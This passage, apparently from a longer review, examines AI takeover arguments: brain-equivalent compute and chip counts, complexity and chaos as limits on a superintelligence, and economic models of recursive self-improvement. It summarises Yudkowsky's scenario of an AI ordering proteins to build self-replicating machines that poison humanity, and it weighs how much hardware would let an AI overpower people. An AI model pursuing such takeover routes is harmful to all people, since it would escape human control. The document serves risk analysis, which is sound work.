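*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to compare the brain with computers. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate the answer in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second.

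- The mechanistic method adds up the arithmetic needed to imitate the brain's parts. Carlsmith assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, and 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each signal. Multiplying these together gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- The functional method takes one part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, finds a program that does a similar job, and scales up to the whole brain.
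- The limit method starts from energy. Twenty watts is enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at the Landauer limit. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.
- The communication method compares how much information moves around the brain with how much moves around computers of known speed.

Carlsmith gave the mechanistic method the most weight. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that matching it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

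These figures describe what would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published the report, Carlsmith compared the task to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many is enough to build a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer.

Cannell considers Carlsmith's range too wide. He puts most of the probability between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, partly because neuroscientists know the number of synapses and their average activity fairly well, and partly because he thinks energy limits rule out much higher values. The second reason depends on his disputed figure for the minimum energy of a synaptic operation, so Carlsmith's range is safer to use.

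### Counting brain-equivalents

A brain-equivalent is the hardware needed to match one human brain on a stated measure. Cannell estimated that the GPUs Nvidia produced in 2021 could together perform 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that is 5 million brain-equivalents, more than the 3.6 million babies born in the United States that year.

The number of brains that existing GPUs could run falls from 5 million to about 5,000 if the limit is memory rather than arithmetic. Cannell assumes that the brain stores about five bits in each of 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which makes 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. A GPU of the time could do a brain's arithmetic but had less than a thousandth of the memory, so it took about 1,000 GPUs to hold one brain. Byrnes had quoted the larger number as evidence that there was already enough hardware for an AI takeover. He crossed it out when he noticed the problem,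 but said 5,000 would be enough too.

A thousand GPUs that together hold one brain's connections can run about a thousand copies of that brain at once, because the copies share those connections. Nvidia's 2021 output could therefore have run about 5 million workers, but only 5,000 different minds. A thousand copies of one excellent programmer would be nearly as useful as a thousand different programmers for some purposes, but might be little better than one for others, such as finding an idea that the original would never have had.

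Today's figures are much larger. Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. It estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and, based on its analysis of who uses them, that about 16 million were running. A chart from the data site Voronoi implies sales of about 4.5 million in the last quarter of that year. Quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that pace, manufacturers sold roughly another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to about 42 million. If four-fifths were running, as at the end of 2025, the installed capacity was about 33 million.

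That extrapolation could easily be off by half. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates have a 90% interval that extends about 1.5-fold in either direction, so the table uses a range of 20 to 50 million. A figure in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) implies about 44 million as early as July, but it draws on a count that includes unfinished sites. The memory row assumes that each H100-equivalent has 80 gigabytes, as an H100 does.

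| What counts as one brain | Nvidia's output in 2021 | AI chips running in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 500 million | 4–10 billion |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 million | 40–100 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 50,000 | 400,000–1 million |
| 125 terabytes of memory | 5,000 | 13,000–32,000 |

The world's AI chips are therefore equivalent to the brains of anything from a small town to more than the entire human population. Nearly all of this uncertainty is about how much computing power it takes to match a brain. Carlsmith's range for that spans a factor of 10,000, while better sales data would narrow each range in the last column by about a factor of two.

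The arithmetic rows also assume that chips reach their advertised peak speed, which they rarely do. And peak speed can understate progress. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The memory row may be too low because an AI might not need as many connections as a brain to do the same work.

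The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, already resembles the factory-sized brain. Its capacity is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or the computing power of about 3 million brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. It has enough memory for a single network nearly 1,000 times the size of a human brain, although nobody knows how to train such a network or how capable it would be.

Cannell predicted in 2022 that GPUs would overtake the combined computing power of all human brains in about a decade. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain and 2.5-fold growth a year, that would happen in 2031 or 2032, so his forecast is on track. His point about energy would matter by then. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that chips equivalent to 15 million H100s needed more than 10 gigawatts in January. Matching 8 billion brains would take about 4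 billion H100-equivalents. At the same efficiency, these would use at least 2.7 terawatts, more than half of Cannell's figure for the whole world. Chips would have to become much more efficient, or growth would have to slow.

### Measurable, but not a crux

The brain's efficiency is one of the easiest things in the dispute to measure, but settling the question would change few minds about the risk. Cannell listed four claims as central, all about the physical limits of computers. One critic basically accepted them but told him that they came nowhere near showing that a superintelligence couldn't improve explosively. Byrnes doubted some of the physics and didn't want to spend time on it, because it "seems not to be a crux for anything".

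Brain efficiency seems to be at least partly a crux for Cannell. But he conceded that nobody can prove or disprove a fast takeoff, and that his claims were unlikely to persuade anyone who already thought it inevitable. He said his claims weakened Yudkowsky's particular argument, which relied on the brain being inefficient. That is reasonable, and much more modest than saying AI isn't dangerous.

A better candidate for a double crux is how much computing an AI would need to overpower humanity. Cannell thinks it would have to be more intelligent than humanity as a whole, which would take a vast amount of hardware and energy. Byrnes thinks a few thousand brain-equivalents might be enough, since Hitler and Stalin each conquered a large part of the world with one brain. But both men had millions of people working and fighting for them, and an AI would also need followers, or robots that could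 replace them. The world has had enough hardware for years if Byrnes is right, and lacks only the software, but it is probably still several years short of enough if Cannell is right. Counting chips more carefully can't settle this, because the two disagree about how capable the AI would have to be.

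## Whether hard problems and chaos limit a superintelligence

An AI with the computing power of millions of brains might gain little from it if extra computing barely helps with the problems that matter. Critics of the risk argument point to three obstacles. Some problems require so much computation that no realistic computer could solve them. Some systems are so sensitive to small disturbances that nobody can predict them far ahead. And living cells may already work about as efficiently as physics allows, which would leave little room for the nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's scenario.

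### Problems that grow exponentially

The problem computer scientists call 3-SAT can be described with a panel of switches and a list of rules, each of which mentions three switches. One rule might be that switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule.

A set of n on-off switches has 2ⁿ possible settings. A computer that checked a billion settings a second would need about a second for 30 switches, 37 years for 60 and 38 million years for 80. Each extra switch doubles the time, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more switches in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

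There are better methods than checking every setting, but nobody has found one that is fast on every possible list of rules. Theorists call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard and is itself in NP. Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that 3-SAT has no fast method, but nobody has proved it.

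Pebblebed, a venture capital firm, argues on its website that hard problems are common enough to limit an AI just as they limit people. Its main example is cryptography, which protects messages with problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve.

Chess shows why hard problems offer less protection against a superintelligence than they seem to. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play takes exponential time when chess is extended to boards of any size. That is a stronger result than anyone has for 3-SAT, because it doesn't rely on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ. Yet an ordinary computer easily beats the best human players, because it only has to find better moves than they do, not perfect ones.

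Many practical problems are also much easier than the worst case. Engineers routinely use 3-SAT solvers to check chip designs with huge numbers of variables, because real designs have regularities that the solvers can use. Codes are an exception, since cryptographers choose problems without such regularities. A superintelligence might well be unable to break a good code, but it could still steal the password or exploit a bug in the surrounding software.

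### A claimed proof that AGI is out of reach

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim. It claims to prove that creating human-like AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow astronomically as situations become more complex. The paper's imagined engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can keep drawing perfect examples of how people behave in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Ingenia needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program, below a certain size, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would.

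The proof links this task to an artificial puzzle.

1. A source produces pairs, each made of a string of bits and a one-bit answer. Either some short, fast program predicts the answer every time, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to tell which.
2. Earlier work by Shuichi Hirahara shows that this puzzle is NP-hard.
3. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the puzzle's pairs as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new pairs.
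4. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and otherwise it wouldn't. Ingenia's method would therefore solve an NP-hard puzzle quickly, which is impossible if P and NP differ in the way theorists expect.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call today's systems "decoys". A follow-up article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI this way.

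Guerzhoy (2024) showed in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof goes wrong when it gives the learning method the puzzle's pairs. A method that learns human behaviour doesn't have to work on arbitrary data, because human behaviour has a lot of structure. Human chess moves, for example, have to obey the rules of chess. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a computer could efficiently generate, which theorists already knew.

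Guerzhoy points out that if we replace human behaviour in the proof with the labelled photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, the same reasoning would also prove that no computer can learn to classify them. Neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

A defender could reply that people can follow any procedure with pen and paper, so human behaviour must include patterns that nobody can learn, such as messages encrypted with a secret key. Guerzhoy answers that predicting such messages without the key is not an interesting test of intelligence. If the examples included people's intermediate steps, or code for the procedures they follow, learning could become much easier. He claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour intractable to learn, not that it is easy to learn.

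This objection succeeds, and we would learn little about danger even from a repaired proof, because the theorem is only about imitating people. Van Rooij and colleagues also predict that careful tests will keep exposing large differences between AI systems and humans. That may well be right, since even the best models had trouble with pictures in psychologists' tests. But a system can outperform people without resembling them, as chess programs do.

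*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It holds that AGI is impossible because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics can't adequately describe. This argument has the same weakness, since AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human Go player without any model of how they think.

### What the refutations of October 2026 changed

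In October 2026, AI systems refuted three conjectures that theorists had long used as evidence that particular problems are hard. The best known is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity, explains the hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on/off switches can be set to satisfy a list of rules that each mention at most three switches. ETH says that, for some constant c above zero, every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps. A stronger version, SETH, says that when rules can mention more switches, no method can do much better than trying every setting.

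OpenAI's AI found a method whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so both hypotheses are false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes them, using a method that an internal Claude model discovered. Both methods can also count how many settings obey the rules.

The other two conjectures concern problems that computers already solve fairly quickly. 3SUM is the problem of finding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps respectively, and the conjectures were that no method could lower those exponents. Claude found a method that does, and *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens it.

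The gains in the table are small. The percentages don't include any extra work in each step of the new methods, which could easily cancel out the gains.

| Problem | Conjectured minimum | New running time | Gain at a realistic size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | about n² | n^1.9992 | 1.6% fewer steps for a billion numbers |
| All-pairs shortest paths | about n³ | n^2.9995 | 0.7% fewer steps for a million points |
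| 3-SAT | 2^(cn) | 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) | none |

For 3SUM, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the new method halved the number of steps. The 3-SAT result is even further from practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the technical name for the rules). That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

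The refutations also leave most hard problems as hard as before. Fortnow notes that they give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating it into 3-SAT creates so many variables that the gain disappears. P versus NP remains open, so problems that were NP-hard in September are still NP-hard, including the puzzle behind the Ingenia proof. Fortnow (2026) writes in *Open No More* that OpenAI's earlier batch of mathematical results, released in September, brought P versus NP no closer to a solution either. The AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

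We can now infer less from ETH and SETH. Suppose someone has a long list of strings of 0s and 1s and wants to find two that never have a 1 in the same place. Theorists had proved that if SETH is true, no method can be much faster than comparing every pair of strings. Since SETH is false, that proof no longer gives us a reason to think the search is slow, though it may be.

This weakens arguments that a superintelligence couldn't do something because experts have failed for decades to find a fast way to do it. A new method may also be followed by simpler ones. By mid-November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had presented a different method for 3SUM that takes only about five pages to explain. The paper also extends that method to refute a related conjecture about finding five, seven or any larger odd number of numbers with a given sum.

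But these hard problems were already becoming less important in practice. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls arguing in 2022 that AI would deliver most of the benefits of P equaling NP while leaving codes intact. He now asks what a proof that P equals NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. If he is right, very few of the limits that Pebblebed describes would constrain a superintelligence in practice.

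### How far ahead anyone can predict

Chaos is a different kind of limit, because faster computing doesn't remove it. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. The forecast horizon, T, is roughly:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

- δ is the error in the first measurement.
- Δ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful.
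- λ is the rate at which errors grow.
- 1/λ is the error-growth time, in which an error becomes about 2.7 times larger.

Measuring a chaotic system's starting point 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast horizon by ln 1,000, or about seven, error-growth times, where one error-growth time is how long errors take to grow 2.7-fold. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another seven. If errors grow 2.7-fold every day, a millionfold improvement in measurement adds about two weeks.

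In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts used a pinball bouncing between round bumpers to illustrate how chaos would limit a superintelligence's predictions. Each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's position by about five, so an error the size of an atom becomes as wide as a bumper after about twelve bounces. Measuring the ball's position 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. Greater intelligence can't change how fast the error grows, although it could help someone get closer to the resulting limit on prediction.

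The formula doesn't rule out every useful long-range forecast. A year's climate can be predictable even when its weather is chaotic, and a casino can predict its yearly profit quite well without being able to predict a single spin of the roulette wheel. Nobody has measured a stable rate of error growth in politics or business, so it is also unclear how well the formula describes them.

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, a 2022 essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, then both computer scientists at Harvard, makes a related argument about human affairs. The further ahead someone plans, they argued, the less extra thinking helps, because too much depends on unpredictable events. They cited a Swedish study in which the heads of large companies scored above average on cognitive tests, but not exceptionally so. They would have expected a bigger difference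 if raw intelligence helped as much in strategy as it does in chess.

Barak and Edelman accepted that AI would far surpass people at tasks with short horizons and clear goals, such as writing code or proving theorems. But they argued that human leaders could use these short-term systems as tools, so an AI with long-term plans of its own would face people with almost the same technical abilities. Its only remaining advantage would be better long-range planning, which they thought would help it little.

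The evidence about company heads, like Chollet's argument from high IQs, is weak because we can infer little about what a machine could do from differences between people. Companies also choose leaders for many qualities besides intelligence, such as the ability to get on with a board.

A small advantage can also be enough if it applies to many decisions. Suppose an AI has a 52% chance of winning each contest with people, and the contests are independent and have equal stakes. After 1,000 contests, it has about an 89% chance of having won more than half. After 10,000, it is almost certain to be ahead. Real decisions aren't independent, however, and one disastrous loss could leave the AI unable to continue. An AI that risked everything on a single plan would therefore have much less protection from unpredictable events.

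An agent can also often act and adjust instead of predicting far ahead. A pinball player can't foresee the tenth bounce but can catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still and aim again, which removes the accumulated error. Similarly, an AI with the goal of controlling a company in five years' time could watch events and adjust its plan every hour, without having to forecast the whole period. This works only if the AI already has some influence over events, and people can correct their mistakes too. But a system that detects and responds to changes faster than its opponents benefits more than they do.

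The strongest part of Barak and Edelman's argument is that people will have powerful AI on their side, which doesn't depend on chaos. It holds only if those systems do what people want and people can tell good advice from bad, so it depends on alignment. Their claim about the returns to planning is easier to test. Researchers could give human teams AI tools that handle only short tasks, then have the teams run simulated businesses in competition with an AI that plans for itself. If the AI's advantage disappeared as the simulated period grew from a week to several years, Barak and Edelman would be right about planning.

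### Nanotechnology and cells

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI's advantage over people comes from new physical technology. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he sketched one way the AI could build it. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades or pays someone to mix the proteins. They assemble into a microscopic factory, which builds machines from a diamond-like material. The machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world, and release a poison inside everyone at the same moment. He expects such machines to surpass living cells partly because strong chemical bonds hold diamond together, whereas much weaker forces keep proteins in shape.

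Cannell answers that cells are already superb nanotechnology. He says they copy DNA and rearrange matter using close to the minimum possible energy, and no superintelligence could build self-copying machines that used significantly less. In his view, evolution has also reached the point where improving a cell in one respect would make it worse in another.

The energy claim can be checked, at least roughly. To copy each letter of DNA, a cell uses about as much energy as it gets from two molecules of ATP, its fuel, which is about 30 times the Landauer limit for the two bits a letter carries. Some of that energy forms the new chemical bond, and some makes copying faster and more accurate, so the room for improvement is less than 30-fold. Cannell's description is therefore reasonable for copying DNA, though one process can't show that cells are near the limit in everything they do.

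A weapon also doesn't have to be energy-efficient to be deadly. A machine that used ten times as much energy as a bacterium could still kill people if the immune system couldn't destroy it. Cannell accepts that an AI might kill much of humanity with an engineered virus, but treats this as a separate threat from Yudkowsky's. His reasons for doubting that it would happen don't follow from thermodynamics. He thinks such an attack would be very difficult, and expects it to become harder as people get better AI of their own. He also doubts that a hostile AI would want to kill people, because they would remain useful to it as efficient, general-purpose robots.

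The need for experiments is a more convincing limit on how quickly all this could happen. Suppose designing a microscopic factory takes 100 rounds of laboratory work, each taking a day and depending on the one before. The project would last more than three months even if the AI did all its thinking instantly. Running thousands of experiments at once helps only if the AI doesn't need the result of one to plan the next.

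Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to need very few rounds. In a 2008 essay he wrote that it could think of general relativity as a possible theory after seeing three frames of a falling apple. But thinking of a theory is much easier than knowing it is true, and a few frames of an apple couldn't distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's. An engineer who has thought of designs that might work still needs to know which ones will.

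AlphaFold's success supports both sides. Theorists have proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in simplified models, yet AlphaFold predicts most natural proteins' shapes well, so worst-case hardness was no barrier. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. Learning from those experiments let it replace many later ones, and nobody has a comparable collection of data about diamond machines.

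### What a takeover would require

These arguments combine proven mathematical results, claims that scientists could test by measurement, and guesses. The table separates the three.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Perfect chess on boards of any size takes exponential time | Theorem |
| No fast method can learn every pattern a computer could efficiently generate | Theorem, if P and NP differ as expected |
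| A well-designed code is impossible to break quickly | Conjecture |
| Errors in a game of pinball grow fivefold with each bounce | Measurable |
| Copying DNA takes close to the minimum energy | Measurable |
| Better thinking brings little advantage over several years | Partly testable in simulations |
| Building a microscopic factory would take few rounds of experiments | Guess |
| An AI could defeat humanity with a modest advantage in planning | Guess |

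The theorems rule out perfect play, universal learning and unlimited foresight. Yudkowsky's scenario requires none of these, and the loss of control that Christiano worries about doesn't even require nanotechnology. To show that the limits of computation or physics keep people safe, someone would have to prove that an AI needs to solve one of the hard problems to take over, and nobody has done so. The lack of a theorem forbidding a takeover within days also doesn't show that one is likely.

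The guess about how many experiments a superintelligence would need is the easiest to improve. Laboratories already use AI to design proteins, so they could record how many rounds of testing each new design takes and compare that with the number human teams need. Yudkowsky's timetable would look more plausible if AI systems reduced a hundred rounds to three on unfamiliar kinds of molecule. If they mostly shortened the thinking between rounds without reducing the number of rounds, the speed of laboratory work would limit progress.

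## Whether AI research done by AI would accelerate

An AI that improves AI needs only computers, while one that designs molecules has to wait for laboratory experiments. If each improvement helps the AI find the next one sooner, progress could speed up on existing chips, and takeoff could be fast. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI's ability to find them, progress will slow even with no people involved. A short equation covers both possibilities, and AI companies have begun to release relevant data.

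### Good's claim and Chollet's objection

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) asked whether each improvement an AI made to itself would increase its abilities enough to make the next improvement come faster. His main evidence was human evolution, in which brains kept growing and becoming more useful without needing vastly more natural selection for each step. This is indirect evidence at best, because the brains that evolved didn't design the ones that came after them.

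In a 2017 essay, Chollet objected that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better tools and better tools to more discoveries. Yet he thought scientific progress had been roughly linear while the resources spent on it grew exponentially, because easy discoveries come first and larger fields spend more effort on coordination. Computer chips are a well-documented example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the usual doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

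Diminishing returns alone don't refute Good's argument. Better AI software gives a company more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, on the same computers, whereas a better chip doesn't create more chip designers. The outcome depends on whether this workforce grows faster than the work gets harder.

### Research on fixed hardware

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), starts from a standard economic model of innovation. Tom Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The model can be written as:

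dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

- A is the quality of the software. If A doubles, reaching a given level of ability takes half as much computing.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A improves.
- R is research effort.
- λ is the return to extra effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. It is usually lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort always produces the same percentage improvement.
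- θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θ × A^(−β) × R^λ. If R stays constant and β is positive, this rate falls as the software improves, which is what Chollet expected.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it increases over time only if λ is greater than β.

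For example, suppose the first doubling of software quality takes a year. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and a thousandfold improvement takes about six years. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the same improvement takes twenty years. After two doublings, the two paths are only about three months apart, so early observations could easily fail to show which one we are on.

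In the accelerating case the equation eventually gives infinite quality, so it must stop applying at some point. Cunningham and colleagues mostly study a weaker condition called self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human staff or computing power. They point out that even fully automated research needn't meet this condition, which Good overlooked.

### When computing power runs short

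AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include this by treating research effort as a mixture of labour, L, whether human or AI, and computing power for experiments, K:

R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight given to computing power, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. At σ = 0, extra researchers are useless without extra computing power. When σ is high, researchers can make up for scarce computing power by choosing experiments more carefully.

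With equal weights and an elasticity of one half, the formula simplifies to R = 2KL/(K + L). If K and L both start at 1, research effort is 1. If computing power stays fixed, ten times as many AI researchers raise research effort to 1.82 and a hundred times as many raise it to 1.98, but no number of them can more than double it.

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. The table keeps the equal weights and the fixed computing power.

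| Elasticity, σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. When σ is exactly 1, labour's weight reduces the benefit, so (1−γ)λ has to exceed β. When σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. They consider a negative β implausible, since human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

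But progress can be very fast without being explosive. At σ = 0.8, research effort could rise sixteenfold, and if λ were 0.7, software would then initially improve about seven times as fast as before. Evidence that computing power limits research doesn't rule out such a speedup unless it also shows that the limit is tight.

People could be a bottleneck too. If they still had to do a tenth of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research would go at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two effects of better software, which lets a company run more AI researchers on each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. While that share stays fixed, each additional AI researcher helps less, so an intelligence explosion may depend on AI becoming more capable as well as more efficient.

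### Estimates of the returns to research

The ratio λ/β can be estimated from past data. When software improves at a steady rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that leading companies' research effort has roughly tripled each year, because both their staff and their computing power have. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that software efficiency also tripled each year. Together, these figures give a ratio of about 1, which is the borderline between progress slowing down and speeding up.

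Other estimates of software progress lead to very different results. The table applies the same calculation to the five estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, assuming that research effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Gain in software efficiency per year | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
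| Initial training, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

In 2025, Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff at the research organisation Forethought, and Thomas Houlden estimated a similarly wide range for the ratio, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They guessed that fully automated AI research would probably produce more than three years of progress in one year, but saw only about a 20% chance of more than ten.

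These ratios probably make an explosion on fixed hardware look too easy, because companies' staff and computing power were growing together. The ratio has to exceed 2 instead of 1 if only AI labour grows, σ is 1, and the weights are equal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives thinking a larger weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of US research spending, which would lower the threshold to about 1.4. Only the last of the five estimates in the table exceeds either threshold.

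In practice, hardware won't stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues describe work by Davidson and other economists showing that several feedback loops can together sustain an acceleration even if each is too weak alone. In one of these loops, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This loop is slower than a software-only loop because somebody has to build the chips and data centres.

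Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies responded by using much more computing per employee. Taken at face value, this implies that σ is about 2.6, which means computing replaces labour easily.

However, models grew so quickly over the same period that a full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the best models instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.1. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make computing power a very tight bottleneck.

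We can't tell from the data which of these results is right. They contain only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct record of research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. For the second estimate, as they acknowledge, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimate of σ wouldn't change, but if the true ratio changed over time, the estimate could be badly distorted.

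### Progress that depends on scale

Another problem with estimates of software progress is that some improvements help only large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that methods for initial training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Part of what looks like better software may therefore result from using more computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only as long as a company has enough computing to use them. An AI working on fixed hardware would then soon stop getting more capable, however good the algorithms it invented, until someone built more data centres.

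They also offer an explanation more favorable to an explosion. Companies have been expanding their computing power rapidly, so their researchers have had strong reason to look for methods that work at large scale and little reason to look for ones that save computing at a fixed scale. If hardware stopped growing, AI systems doing research might find many of these computing-saving methods. Some evidence suggests they exist. Cunningham and colleagues write that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. That is about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than Gundlach's figure for small models.

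Improvements may also come in spurts. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage free would halve the total cost, and then progress would stall. A program that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can get at most twice as fast. A company could therefore see a real acceleration that fades after a year or two.

### What 25 researchers expected

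Few practitioners dismiss the idea of AI improving AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at leading AI companies, four who had left them and nine academics. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the premise that AI could recursively improve itself.

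The interviewees disagreed about how hard it would be to automate AI research. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth. Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas.

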